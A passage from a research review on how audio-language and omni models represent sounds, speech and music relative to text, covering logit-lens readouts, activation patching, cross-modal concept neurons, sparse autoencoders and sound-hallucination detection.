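To test whether Qwen3-Omni uses the information at the audio positions, Fan and colleagues took ten clips on which it answered correctly with the sound but wrongly with the spectrogram blanked out. They then copied the audio-position states from the intact run into the blanked run, one band at a time.

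| Band copied | Correct answers restored | Share of the original preference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

By the last fifth of the network, the audio positions no longer affect these answers, because the information has already moved to the text positions. Copying the middle-layer states at the text positions also restored nine answers. This fits the activation patching by Chen and colleagues, who also found that sound information moved to the text positions.

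This is good causal evidence that the model uses the sound, although it comes from only ten clips. It does not show that the model uses the readable words, because copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, including acoustic information that the logit lens can't display. To test whether the model uses the words, researchers would have to remove only the "lion" direction from the hidden states for a recording of a roar and check whether the answer changed.

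Fan and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Skipping the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 points, but skipping any interior layer lowered it by no more than 10. If the middle layers hold a workspace, no single layer is essential to it.

### The words that appear

The model can produce a word for a sound even when the clip doesn't contain that word. In a recording of a train, the top-ranked word at some audio positions was "rail", most consistently at layer 19. A roar produced "lions", also at layer 19. At one position in a skateboard recording, the model produced the Chinese for "rolling", then words for the skateboard, and later the Chinese for "skiing", which faded without reaching the top rank.

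As a check, Fan and colleagues searched ten clips for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". The right concept appeared in 1 to 34% of the combinations of position and layer they examined, while the unrelated words appeared in 0.12%. The main exception was "trumpet" in a recording of a whip, at 1.3%. They suggest that the crack of a whip resembles a burst from a brass instrument.

The examples were chosen by hand to illustrate a range of readouts, so they can't show how often a sound becomes readable. Within a clip, the concept appeared at only 4 to 30% of the audio positions, and a randomly chosen position often gave nothing meaningful. Taking each word's best rank across positions and layers makes up for this. A typical clip has 48 audio positions, so over 22 layers each word gets more than 1,000 chances to rank well.

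The collection also mixes sounds with speech, and its most striking example is a speech recording paired with a question about which president had to resign. The model's own transcript of the recording was garbled, but the readout included "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference without written reasoning. "Nixon" was one of the answer options, but the audio positions could not have copied it from there. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transcript doesn't prove the speaker never said these words, so the effect may be closer to latent transcription than to inference. Either way, the example provides little evidence about how the model represents sounds such as a roar or a rumble.

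### Chinese words for English questions

The prompts were all in English, yet 38.5% of the top-ranked readouts were Chinese and 52.6% were English. These figures come from about 864,000 readouts over 948 clips and cover only real words. In one music clip, the concept appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model represents the concept independently of any language, and that the logit lens displays it as the nearest word.

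Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, take Chinese words in an English setting as a sign that the logit lens works poorly for audio. They note that its output at audio positions is often incoherent or unrelated to the sound, so they use a different method.

Both views can be partly right. The Chinese word for "music" was the top readout at some point in 30% of music clips and in 6% of the others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common in recordings of birdsong as elsewhere. These words clearly depend on the sound. But words for music and birds make up a small part of the 38.5%, and nobody has checked how much of the rest is meaningful. It would also help to know how often Chinese appears when the same model reads English text. If the share were similar, the mixture would come from the backbone and have little to do with sound.

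### The same clip as sound and as a caption

Fan and colleagues also had Qwen3-Omni describe each clip in a caption that left out emotion, and then answer the same question from the caption alone. On 1,000 clips, the model scored 7.6 points higher with the recording than with the caption, and 11.1 points higher on questions about sounds. In one case, the readout for a roar contained "lion" and the model answered correctly. With the caption, "lion" appeared almost nowhere except in the printed options, and the model chose "wolf".

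For 73 clips, the model answered correctly from the recording but not from the caption. When it was given the caption, the wrong concept usually took over early, at a median of 12% of the network's depth. We would expect this if the caption itself lacked the detail needed to answer correctly.

A better caption can sometimes avoid this loss. The caption here could have included the word "lion", and with a good enough caption, a model can score nearly as well as it does from the audio. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71.6% of the questions in MMAU, a broad audio benchmark, from the recordings and 70.9% from its own detailed captions. On the harder MMAR benchmark, it scored 74.7% and 71.8%. The text model Qwen3-8B scored 62.0% on MMAR from Gemini's captions, compared with 56.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni from the audio itself. A long description therefore contains enough information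 about the sound to answer many benchmark questions.

### When a model names a sound that isn't there

Audio models sometimes describe events that a recording doesn't contain. Sun and colleagues studied this in Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini. They first found that Audio Flamingo 3 attended to the audio about as much when naming an absent sound as when naming a real one, though its attention could concentrate on different positions.

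To find out what those positions represent, they adapted the latent lens, using a large set of sound captions as the reference text. Before applying this to errors, they tested it on recordings with known labels. In 58 to 64% of cases, at least one of the five nearest captions described the labelled sound. The figure was 3 to 6% with silence and 5 or 6% with shuffled labels.

This is some of the best evidence that sounds and their descriptions lie close together in the middle layers. It also suggests that the sparse readouts in Qwen3-Omni result partly from the logit lens. The scoring was generous because it accepted broader or narrower labels, but the controls were scored the same way. As with speech, the latent lens can't show that a bark is nearer to text than to other audio.

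In one example, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly reported flowing water but wrongly reported a bleating goat. The captions nearest to the audio positions it attended to when writing "water" supported that word, while those nearest to the positions it attended to when writing "goat" described something else.

Sun and colleagues turned this mismatch into a detector that flags an event if too few of the retrieved captions support it. On recordings from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, it caught 66% of the events that Audio Flamingo 3 described but that were absent from the recordings, and 86% of the events it flagged were absent. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 62% and 60%. These results are probably optimistic because, according to the appendix, the test clips were chosen after the outcomes were known.

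Many of these errors evidently arise after the sound has been mapped, rather than from mapping it to the wrong concept, perhaps because the language model gives a goat a high probability in that kind of scene. If a sound were mapped close to the wrong concept, the error would look well supported and the detector would miss it. Such cases may account for some of the third that it failed to catch. The whip that briefly yielded "trumpet" is a mild example. It resembles the spoken "lime" that became "line", but the confusion is between objects that sound alike rather than words.

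Muting the part of a recording that leads a model to name one sound can also stop it from naming others. When Sun and colleagues muted the ten positions that mattered most for "goat", the model stopped mentioning both the goat and the water. They therefore protected the positions behind well-supported events before muting the others. The share of named events that were absent from the recording fell from 22.7% to 14.9% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.5% to 21.4% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but hardly changed in Step-Audio 2 mini.

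### Naming a sound and transcribing a word

A transcript has one correct word for each spoken word, in a fixed order, but a description of other sounds does not. If a dog barks outside a station while a train passes and rain falls, a good description could list these in any order or leave one out. A model that puts "dog", "rain" and "rail" at scattered positions may therefore have identified everything that matters, although the same scattering would make a poor transcript of speech.

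The right label is also partly a matter of choice, since "dog", "bark" and "animal" can all be correct for the same clip. Sun and colleagues' results depend heavily on how strictly they match labels. In the same Audio Flamingo 3 responses, the share of absent events was 14.9% when they accepted both broader and narrower labels, and 36.0% when they accepted broader labels but not narrower ones. When they required exact labels, their detector's precision dropped from 86% to 55%. Low similarity between a sound and one label is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the model's hidden state may be closer to another valid label.

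Some acoustic detail has no label. A caption longer than "train passing" can add that the train was fast and its pitch was falling, but it still fits a range of sounds. No single word corresponds to a direction that represents the exact pitch.

Lu and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much a transcript and a caption each preserve of a recording. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about a recording, giving it either Whisper's transcript or a detailed caption. The table shows Gemini's accuracy in percent.

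| Questions about | MMAU, transcript | MMAU, caption | MMAR, transcript | MMAR, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 79.0 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| Sounds | 52.6 | 68.8 | 41.2 | 64.9 |
| Music | 53.6 | 66.5 | 44.7 | 49.0 |

Adding the caption to the transcript raises scores by 16 to 24 points for sounds, but by little or nothing for speech. With the transcript alone, the model still scores fairly high on sounds, probably because it can guess answers from the questions and some of these clips include people talking.

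### Music

Music seems to be readable mainly as a broad category. The top readouts in Qwen3-Omni included words for "music" in several languages. Ngo and Kim's probe also linked recordings of some instruments to their names, even when it had not learned those classes. With AudioMAE and GPT-2 XL, for instance, "bass guitar" was among the top three names for 78% of bass guitar clips, but with PANN the probe failed completely for the harp.

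The finer details of music are harder to put into text. On MMAR, a detailed caption raised accuracy on music questions by only 4 points, and none of the five commercial models that Lu and colleagues tested scored above 51% using the captions. The captions may have left out details needed to answer the questions, but the text models are also part of the problem. On written questions about music theory, 12 open models averaged 52.9%, where guessing would average 25%.

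Musical notation is the closest thing music has to a transcript, because it records notes in order. Pairing a recording of a melody with its written notes would therefore make a better test than pairing it with the word "music". If the notes became readable one after another in the middle layers, music would in that respect be more like speech than like the rumble of a train. None of these studies ran this test.

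## Neurons and sparse features that respond to both audio and text

Overall similarity can't establish that the rumble of a train and the word "train" activate the same neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Written descriptions activate only the first two, recordings activate only the last two, and each recording produces the same pair of values as its description. The distances between recordings then match the distances between their descriptions, so CKA, which measures overall similarity, is 1 even though no neuron responds to both.

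Good evidence that audio and text share a unit for a concept has three parts. The unit should respond to the concept in both modalities, and less to other concepts. Raising its activation should push the model's answer towards the concept. Removing it should make the model worse at recognizing the concept while leaving unrelated abilities mostly intact.

### Finding the shared neurons

In October 2026, Lin, Yang and colleagues looked for all three kinds of evidence in the same models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio (*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*). The developers of the first two trained the backbone further on audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps its Llama 3.1 8B backbone frozen and, whenever it detects speech, also gives the backbone a Whisper transcript.

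The team used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the animal making a sound (nine labels), the speaker's emotion (five), the speaker's gender (two) and the language spoken (eight). For each label they wrote five short descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry". The text therefore resembles the model's expected answer rather than something an angry person might write.

The neurons belong to the feed-forward step of each layer. Each one responds to a particular pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it. Qwen2.5-Omni has 530,432 of them. To find the ones that respond to anger in a voice, Lin and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the audio positions of the angry recordings and subtracted its average for the other emotions:

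distinctiveness = mean activation for "angry" − mean activation for the other labels

They did the same for the written descriptions, took the 100 or 200 highest-scoring neurons in each modality, and kept those on both lists as the cross-modal concept neurons.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni it averaged 0.174, or about 30 neurons in common between two lists of 100. Two random lists would hardly ever have any in common. But lists for non-matching emotions, such as angry recordings and descriptions of happiness, still had about 20 in common. Perhaps some neurons vary so much between labels that they end up on many lists. The difference in overlap between matching and non-matching labels is therefore more informative than the overlap for matching labels alone. This difference was statistically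 significant for animals, emotions and languages in all three models. Gender has too few labels for the test.

In every case, whether the labels matched accounted for less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity over all the neurons, but for 9 to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap. Units can therefore be clearly shared even when whole vectors match only weakly, as some did in earlier sections.

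### Steering and removing them

For the steering test, Lin and colleagues played the model a recording with one label, such as "sad", and shifted the neurons for another label, such as "happy". They set the shift to a multiple of the difference between those neurons' average activations for written descriptions of "happy" and "sad". They had used recordings to help select the neurons, but the direction of the shift came from text alone. They then counted how often the model chose "happy" in a multiple-choice question.

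For 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label, this raised the rate significantly more than shifting random sets of neurons did. Those 42 comprise 18 of the 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% without steering and at most 45% with a random set.

The results on silent recordings also leave open the possibility that the neurons could just be making the word "happy" a more likely answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, about half to three quarters of each emotion's neurons are in the last quarter of the layers, close to the output. But Lin and colleagues found that random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had much less effect than this model's emotion neurons. When they steered only the audio positions, the emotion neurons' advantage over random sets shrank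 to between 54 and 82% of its original size, so at least part of the effect passes through the model's representation of the recording.

The removal test set the neurons for all of a task's labels to zero, in increasing numbers, until accuracy fell by more than a tenth and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition reached this point with 1,618 neurons removed, while none of the other three tasks did until 71,812 were removed. The task whose neurons were removed failed first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, although the result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 was unstable. The neurons don't seem to depend on the exact label word. When "furious" replaced "angry", and similar synonyms replaced the other emotion labels, the method selected largely the same neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, and removing them did nearly the same damage.

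The removal test needed many more neurons than the overlap test, which used only the top 100 or 200 for each label. These larger sets include lower-ranked neurons, which are less specific to the label. Removing an equal number of neurons chosen only for their response to audio did about as much harm as removing the shared ones. Recognition depends on shared neurons, but also on others.

### Animals, voices and languages compared

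The table compares the four attributes. The first three numeric columns give the overlap between audio and text lists for matching labels, divided by the overlap for non-matching labels.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Labels steered, all models | Models where removal hit the right task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 2.62 | 2.63 | 1.26 | 12 of 27 | 2 of 3 |
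| Emotion | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 13 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Gender | 2.07 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Spoken language | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.43 | 14 of 24 | 2 of 3 |

The experiment tests whether a model links attributes such as the sound of French to phrases such as "speaking French". None of these attributes is the content of speech, so it can't show whether spoken and written "train" share neurons, or how spoken words compare with the attributes it did test. It does show that a model can share units between audio and text when there are no words to transcribe.

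Animal sounds have the most label-specific overlap in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, so sharing does not seem to depend on the presence of speech. Emotion has some of the least label-specific overlap in these two models, but its neurons are the easiest to steer. Many emotion neurons may represent broad qualities such as "unpleasant", which would explain both results and fit the earlier evidence on valence and arousal. Such a neuron could appear on the lists for both anger and sadness and still influence the answer. The steering results are harder to compare across attributes, because a clear bark may be more difficult to override than an ambiguous tone of voice.

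DeSTA2.5-Audio does worst on animals and languages. Its transcripts can explain the language result, since at least 83% were recognizably in the language spoken, so the backbone gets the answer as text. Animal clips almost never produce a transcript, so the cause there may be the frozen backbone or the different model family.

DeSTA2.5-Audio's developers never changed the backbone's weights to handle audio, yet some of the neurons that respond to descriptions of emotion also respond to emotional voices, and steering them worked for four of the five emotions. So the adapter must be activating neurons that text training had already produced. This is some of the most direct support for the shared-feature account in aspects of speech other than the words.

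### Recognizing a language and choosing one

A neuron that responds to German may help the model recognize German input or write German. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models*, by Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, distinguishes these roles by comparing translation into English with speech transcription. In translation into English, the input language varies but the output language doesn't, so a neuron that is active specifically for German must be responding to the input. The researchers call these language-representation neurons. In transcription, the output language varies too. Neurons that are active specifically for German in this task are candidates for language-control neurons, and an intervention can test whether they affect what the model writes.

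The team used 1,000 sentences in each of five languages (German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese), all read by one synthetic voice. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons that best distinguished it from the others in speech, and separately the 1,000 that best distinguished it in text.

The overlaps given earlier, 5 to 7% in SeamlessM4T and 45 to 47% in Qwen2-Audio, are for language-representation neurons. A neuron counted as shared if it was on the other modality's list for any of the five languages, so some overlap would occur by chance. For random neurons from the same parts of the models, the overlap was 14 to 16%. SeamlessM4T shared fewer neurons than this baseline, while Qwen2-Audio shared about three times as many. In Qwen2-Audio, the shared neurons also represented the same language in both modalities. In SeamlessM4T, this was clearest for the first output token,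 and at later tokens more of the overlap was between related languages.

Nakai and colleagues suggest that the encoders may explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started as Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech, while SeamlessM4T's first learned from speech alone. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing these two can't show whether the encoders are the cause.

The researchers set the neurons they had identified during speech transcription to values typical of another language, then asked SeamlessM4T to repeat written text. With neurons selected at the eleventh output token, an average of 40% of the output switched to the target language's script, compared with 81% when the model transcribed speech. Doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. Neurons found through speech can therefore change the output language when the input is text.

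The switch mainly affected vocabulary. One German sentence contained scattered Chinese words after the switch, and a Chinese transcription kept the German verb position. In a small sample checked by hand, half of the steered transcriptions became repetitive. Some sharing is expected because both tasks use the same decoder to produce written output.

Qwen2-Audio shared far more representation neurons, but its control neurons had much weaker effects and often failed to transfer to text. When the researchers tried to turn repeated Japanese text into German, the selected neurons did no better than random ones. A model can evidently use shared neurons to recognize a language without having an equally shared mechanism for choosing which language to produce. The researchers did not remove the shared representation neurons, so the 45 to 47% figure shows only that these neurons respond in both modalities,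 not that the model needs them.

### Features before and inside the backbone

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) studied the encoder stage, before any text-trained backbone is involved. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features for each layer of two encoders, HuBERT and the small version of Whisper.

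Many of the features respond to speech sounds. Aparin and colleagues labelled each feature with the phoneme it most often accompanied, and then found the right phoneme among the active features for 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. Other features responded to laughter, sighs and sneezes, and HuBERT had one for whispering. Automatic captioning suggested that some features responded to birdsong, alarms and guitars. The team found no single feature that reliably identified the labelled category of animal sounds, and concluded that the encoders spread this information over many features.

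Even a simple speech sound was spread across many features. To make the spoken letter "A" unrecognizable, the researchers had to remove about 1,150 features, or 19% of the dictionary. For other vowels, they had to remove more than 27%. The two encoders also had few features in common. At the last layer, only about 180 of the 6,144 features in one had a close counterpart in the other, whereas more than half reappeared when the researchers retrained a dictionary on the same encoder. Backbones with different encoders may therefore start from quite different features.

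Animal sounds had no reliable single feature in these encoders, but they had the most specific cross-modal neurons in two of Lin and colleagues' backbones. The backbone may assemble the category "dog" from scattered acoustic cues, as the shared-feature account would predict. Or the larger encoders in those models may already contain such a category, which the results from the small Whisper can't rule out.

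Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained sparse autoencoders at layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio's backbone. For each feature, they found the four clips that activated it most strongly and for the largest share of their length. An audio model captioned the clips, and a text model named what the captions had in common. Experts listened to the clips for 50 features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for raw neurons named the same way.

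The named features matched human sound labels better in deeper layers, with an F1 score of 0.49 at layer 5 and 0.60 at layer 26. Raising the "happy" feature changed the model's answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings and 68% of sad ones, while the same intervention on raw neurons did so for 13% and 8%.

The backbone contains features for recognizable kinds of sound, and the model uses some of them. But Faisal and colleagues searched only audio clips, so a feature they named "happy" might not activate when the model reads the word "happy". Running written descriptions through the same autoencoder would be an easy way to check.

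### Features that fire on text, speech or both

In June 2026, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues made this comparison within a single dictionary in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied CosyVoice3, which reads text aloud. Its backbone, the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, receives instructions and a text, then generates 25 speech tokens for each second of audio. The team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features at several layers.

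They classified each feature by the 20 positions where it was most active. A feature counted as audio if at least 80% of these were speech tokens, as text if at most 20% were, and as mixed otherwise. A language model then described each feature using the surrounding text, one-second audio clips, or both. The table gives the percentage of features of each type.

| Layer | Text | Audio | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
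| 0 (token vectors) | 12.3 | 45.1 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 74.3 | 4.1 |
| 23 (last) | 83.1 | 14.3 | 2.6 |

Mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12, halfway through the network, and were still at 40.9% in layer 14 before nearly disappearing. This resembles the usual pattern of modalities coming together in the middle layers and separating towards the output. One reason for caution is that the share was almost as high at layer 0, where the model hasn't yet combined any information across positions. A feature counts as mixed even if it fires on unrelated things in text and speech. The shift to text at the last layer may also be partly an artefact, because the data for that layer came mostly from text positions.

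The descriptions of layer 20 features support this caution. Koriagin and colleagues tested how well each description predicted which new examples would activate the feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, descriptions of text features scored 0.92, audio features 0.65 and mixed features 0.56. Most mixed features therefore had no single description that fitted both the text and the speech that activated them.

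A few features responded to both text and speech. One responded to the word "middle" in the written input and in the generated speech, another responded to the sound "ohl" in both, and a third linked written and spoken hesitations. The "middle" feature is the closest thing in these studies to a unit for the same word in speech and writing. However, CosyVoice3 was trained to turn text into speech, which directly encouraged it to link the two. A model that only takes in speech, without generating it, may not have such a feature.

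Steering shows that some of the features control the generated speech. Steering one raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79, and steering others changed the speaker's apparent gender or speaking speed. But the team didn't steer the "middle" feature or the other clear mixed features, so their effect on the output is unknown.

CosyVoice3 also had separate features for some concepts that occur in both text and audio. Some text features responded to written markers of laughter, while an audio feature responded to the sound of laughter. The model may represent written and audible laughter separately, or the autoencoder may have split one concept into separate features.

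### One concept, two directions

A sparse autoencoder can split a concept into separate text and audio features if its direction differs between the modalities, even when the two directions are fairly close. Suppose written "train" has the direction *t* = (1, 0) and the sound of a train has the direction *s* = (0.6, 0.8), giving a cosine similarity of 0.6. A later neuron that reads the direction halfway between them, about (0.89, 0.45), gets 0.89 from both, so the rest of the model can still treat them as one concept.

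The autoencoder has a different goal, which is to reconstruct its input with few active features. If it can activate only one feature per input, it has two options:

- With one feature for *t* and another for *s*, it reconstructs both vectors perfectly.
- With a single feature halfway between them, it gets each vector slightly wrong, with a squared error of (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, or a fifth of the vector's squared length.

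A sparse autoencoder with enough capacity will learn two features, one for the written word and one for its sound. A researcher who finds them might wrongly conclude that the model shares nothing between text and audio.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (June 2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues identified this problem in models that match images with text. They trained separate autoencoders on image vectors and text vectors, then paired image features with text features that tended to be active for the same image and caption. The paired features usually pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.58 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen. Even the pairs that were most consistently active together rarely pointed in exactly the same direction.

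Developers can discourage splitting with an extra penalty. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, use one that compares the feature activations *z* and *w* of a matching pair:

penalty = λ × sum over features *i* of √(*z*ᵢ² + *w*ᵢ²)

In the example, two separate features have a sparsity penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. One shared feature, with an activation of 0.89 for each input, has a penalty of about 1.26λ but adds a total reconstruction error of 0.4. The shared feature therefore gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.54. Whether "train" appears as one feature or two can thus depend on a setting of the autoencoder, even when the model under study is unchanged.

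Kaushik and colleagues tested this on audio using a music version of CLAP, a pair of encoders trained to give a recording and its caption similar vectors. An ordinary autoencoder learned many features that responded only to music or only to text. Matching recordings to genre names with these features was 37.6% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the original CLAP vectors and 70.5% for features from an autoencoder trained with the penalty. Most of the information linking music to genre names was therefore present in CLAP, but the ordinary autoencoder had obscured it.

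The two teams disagree about the cause. Kaushik and colleagues blame how autoencoders learn, and prove that a split dictionary for well-matched vectors can always be extended to one whose features overlap across modalities. Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue that the directions really differ and that merging them loses detail. They instead keep separate dictionaries and match the features afterwards. On image-text vectors, this method ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for the penalty, but the penalty was slightly better at classifying images (26.6% against 25.1%). For broad music genres, the near-complete recovery suggests that merging loses little detail.

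Evidence on the directions themselves is less direct for audio. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied CLAP models for general sounds. They searched for pairs of directions, one for text and one for audio, along which captions and their recordings vary together most strongly. The strongest pairs represented content such as traffic with birdsong, speech or machinery, and the two directions in each were well aligned. Alignment dropped to low values within about the first 100 of 1,024 pairs. Using only those 100 pairs matched captions with recordings about as well as using the full vectors.

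This could mean that the main sound categories have similar directions in both modalities but finer content doesn't. However, the correlation between text and audio was also weak in the later pairs, at 0.23 or less, so many of them may not represent the same concept. Subtracting the average difference between the modalities, as in the earlier constant-shift example, would not remove this mismatch.

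CLAP is trained directly to give recordings and their captions similar vectors, and it has no language model backbone in which audio and text pass through the same layers. The size of the mismatch in a backbone such as Qwen2-Audio's is still unknown. Researchers could measure it by training one dictionary on text positions and another on audio positions, matching features that respond to the same concept, and comparing their directions. They could then steer the model's answer about a recording with the text feature alone to test whether the difference matters in the later layers. Lin and colleagues' steering with directions taken from text suggests that it often doesn't, at least for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni.

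## Speech, sound and images compared with one another

Few researchers have tested audio and images in the same experiment. Most have compared one or the other with text, using different models, data and scores, so even similar results are hard to compare. For example, *LatentLens* found an interpretable description for about two thirds of image positions, and Sun, Lv and colleagues' audio version named the right sound slightly less often. This difference doesn't show that pictures are closer to text than sounds are, because the AI judge in the image study also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, while the audio study required a match with the clip's label.

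### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would present the same concepts to one model in several forms. For "dog", these would be the written word, a recording of someone saying it, a bark and a photograph. Adding a written translation, such as the Spanish "perro", would show how speech, sound and images compare with a second language.

The non-matching examples would have to be equally difficult in every form. If the test compares a bark with a meow, it should compare a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, not one of a bridge. The number of positions also matters, because a picture in Qwen2.5-Omni can easily fill ten times as many positions as a one-second bark, which would give it ten times as many chances in any score based on the best match.

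Even this design would cover only things that people can both see and hear. The spoken word "late", for example, has no equivalent noise or photograph. A test of whole sentences would need different forms, such as the same sentence in writing, in speech and in a photograph of a sign.

Wang, Dang and colleagues' study of emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni comes close to the first design. Speech had no clear advantage over images in that study, but the samples were too small to detect a slight one.

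### The same question with a recording or a picture

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, compared audio directly with images. They tested three omni models, which process text, sound and images in one backbone, on questions from XModBench, a benchmark that presents equivalent content in different modalities. Each model answered every multiple-choice question twice, once with a recording and once with an image, with the same four options in the same order. The table shows how often the two answers differed.

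| Model | "External" tasks (1,350 questions) | "Spatial" tasks (465 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |

Two independent guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time, so the models may have guessed on many of the spatial questions. Cho and Park don't specify whether the recordings contain speech, other sounds or both. They also had no text condition, so their experiment can't show whether audio or images are closer to text.

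Cho and Park show where the answers to the recording and the image separate inside the model. They examined the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model chooses a letter. A probe could predict the model's eventual answer increasingly well from about the middle of the network onwards. The probe relied on three directions, called the answer subspace. When the recording and the image led to different answers, their hidden states were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times as far apart in this subspace as when the answers agreed.

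A second probe, which used everything outside the answer subspace, predicted with 66 to 73% accuracy (chance is 50%) whether the answers would differ. But moving the hidden state along the two main directions that this probe used changed very few answers. When Cho and Park instead moved it within the answer subspace for only one modality, on questions where the answers had agreed, 77 to 100% of the pairs came to disagree. When they applied the same shift to both modalities, 5 to 25% did.

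The contrast is good evidence that a readable signal need not influence the answer. It is weaker evidence about what causes natural disagreements, because the shifts were 40 standard deviations long, while naturally disagreeing pairs were only two to three apart. A shift of two standard deviations changed about 7% of answers.

Another probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the model had received a recording or an image. That doesn't rule out shared features, since a text model's hidden states also reveal the language of its input. The prompts for recordings and images differed slightly in wording, so the probe may have detected the wording instead.

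### What a written description adds

*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether omni models answer better if they first describe a recording or image in words. The model wrote a description, then answered with both the description and the original input available. This raised scores by about 7 points on average across seven models.

The benefit depended heavily on which input the model described. The table gives accuracy in percent on OmniBench, whose questions require both an image and a recording. "Correct" descriptions came with the benchmark, and the models wrote the others in a separate step before answering.

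| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and recording | 45.2 | 24.3 |
| Plus the model's image description | 40.2 | 23.8 |
| Plus the model's audio description | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Plus a correct image description | 39.9 | 26.0 |
| Plus a correct audio description | 53.1 | 40.8 |
| Image replaced with the model's description | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| Recording replaced with the model's description | 42.6 | 29.7 |

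A correct audio description raised Qwen's score by 8 points and Gemma's by more than 16. A correct image description lowered Qwen's score and barely raised Gemma's. The models evidently missed or failed to use much more of the relevant information in the recordings than in the images. Gemma even scored higher with only its own description of the recording than with both the description and the recording.

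An and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Models that answered directly gave little attention to the audio, and the description step increased that attention. The content of the recordings may be another reason. The instructions asked for an exact transcript of any speech, which can preserve every word, whereas an image description has to leave out most of the picture.

Results for different kinds of audio partly support this second explanation. Writing a description raised accuracy on questions with speech by 10 to 13 points in all four models tested. For sound events, the gain ranged from 1 to 9 points. For music, it was under 2 points in the two Qwen models and 18 to 20 in the two Gemma models. Converting audio to text therefore helped most consistently with speech, although speech already has a written form that the model could recover internally. Hsu and colleagues also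 found that giving Qwen2.5-Omni a Whisper transcript helped.

An and colleagues also measured how closely each audio, video or text position in the input matched the written response. They took each position's highest cosine similarity with any position in the response, using the last layer. Text positions scored higher than audio and video positions, even when the text had nothing to do with the question. Shared meaning can't explain the irrelevant text's scores, so the measure must partly reflect that the input and the response are both text.

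The claim that models "know" more than they express also depends on a lenient test. A model passed if its description mentioned at least one key element of the correct one. Recognizing one element is much easier than combining a recording with an image to answer a question. The gains from descriptions are better evidence that models underuse audio.

### Words at image positions

Wu and colleagues ran the semantic hub test on images as well as on SALMONN's sound clips. They used 1,000 captioned photographs and two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, an image was more similar to its own caption than to other captions, although training had not explicitly rewarded this similarity. SALMONN gave the same kind of result for sounds and their labels. The margins for images and sounds can't be compared, because a caption describes a whole scene while a label such as "duck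 quacking" names one event.

In a simpler test, Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images filled with a single colour. They applied the logit lens to the image positions and checked whether the top word, out of the whole vocabulary, was the colour's name. In some middle layers it was at more than 20% of positions, but most positions didn't produce the word, even though the images contained nothing else to name. Fan and colleagues' results for sound in Qwen3-Omni were similarly uneven.

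With ordinary photographs, LLaVA's image positions favoured the name of the object shown there over that of a randomly chosen object. Chameleon's did so in only one middle layer, where the difference was not statistically significant.

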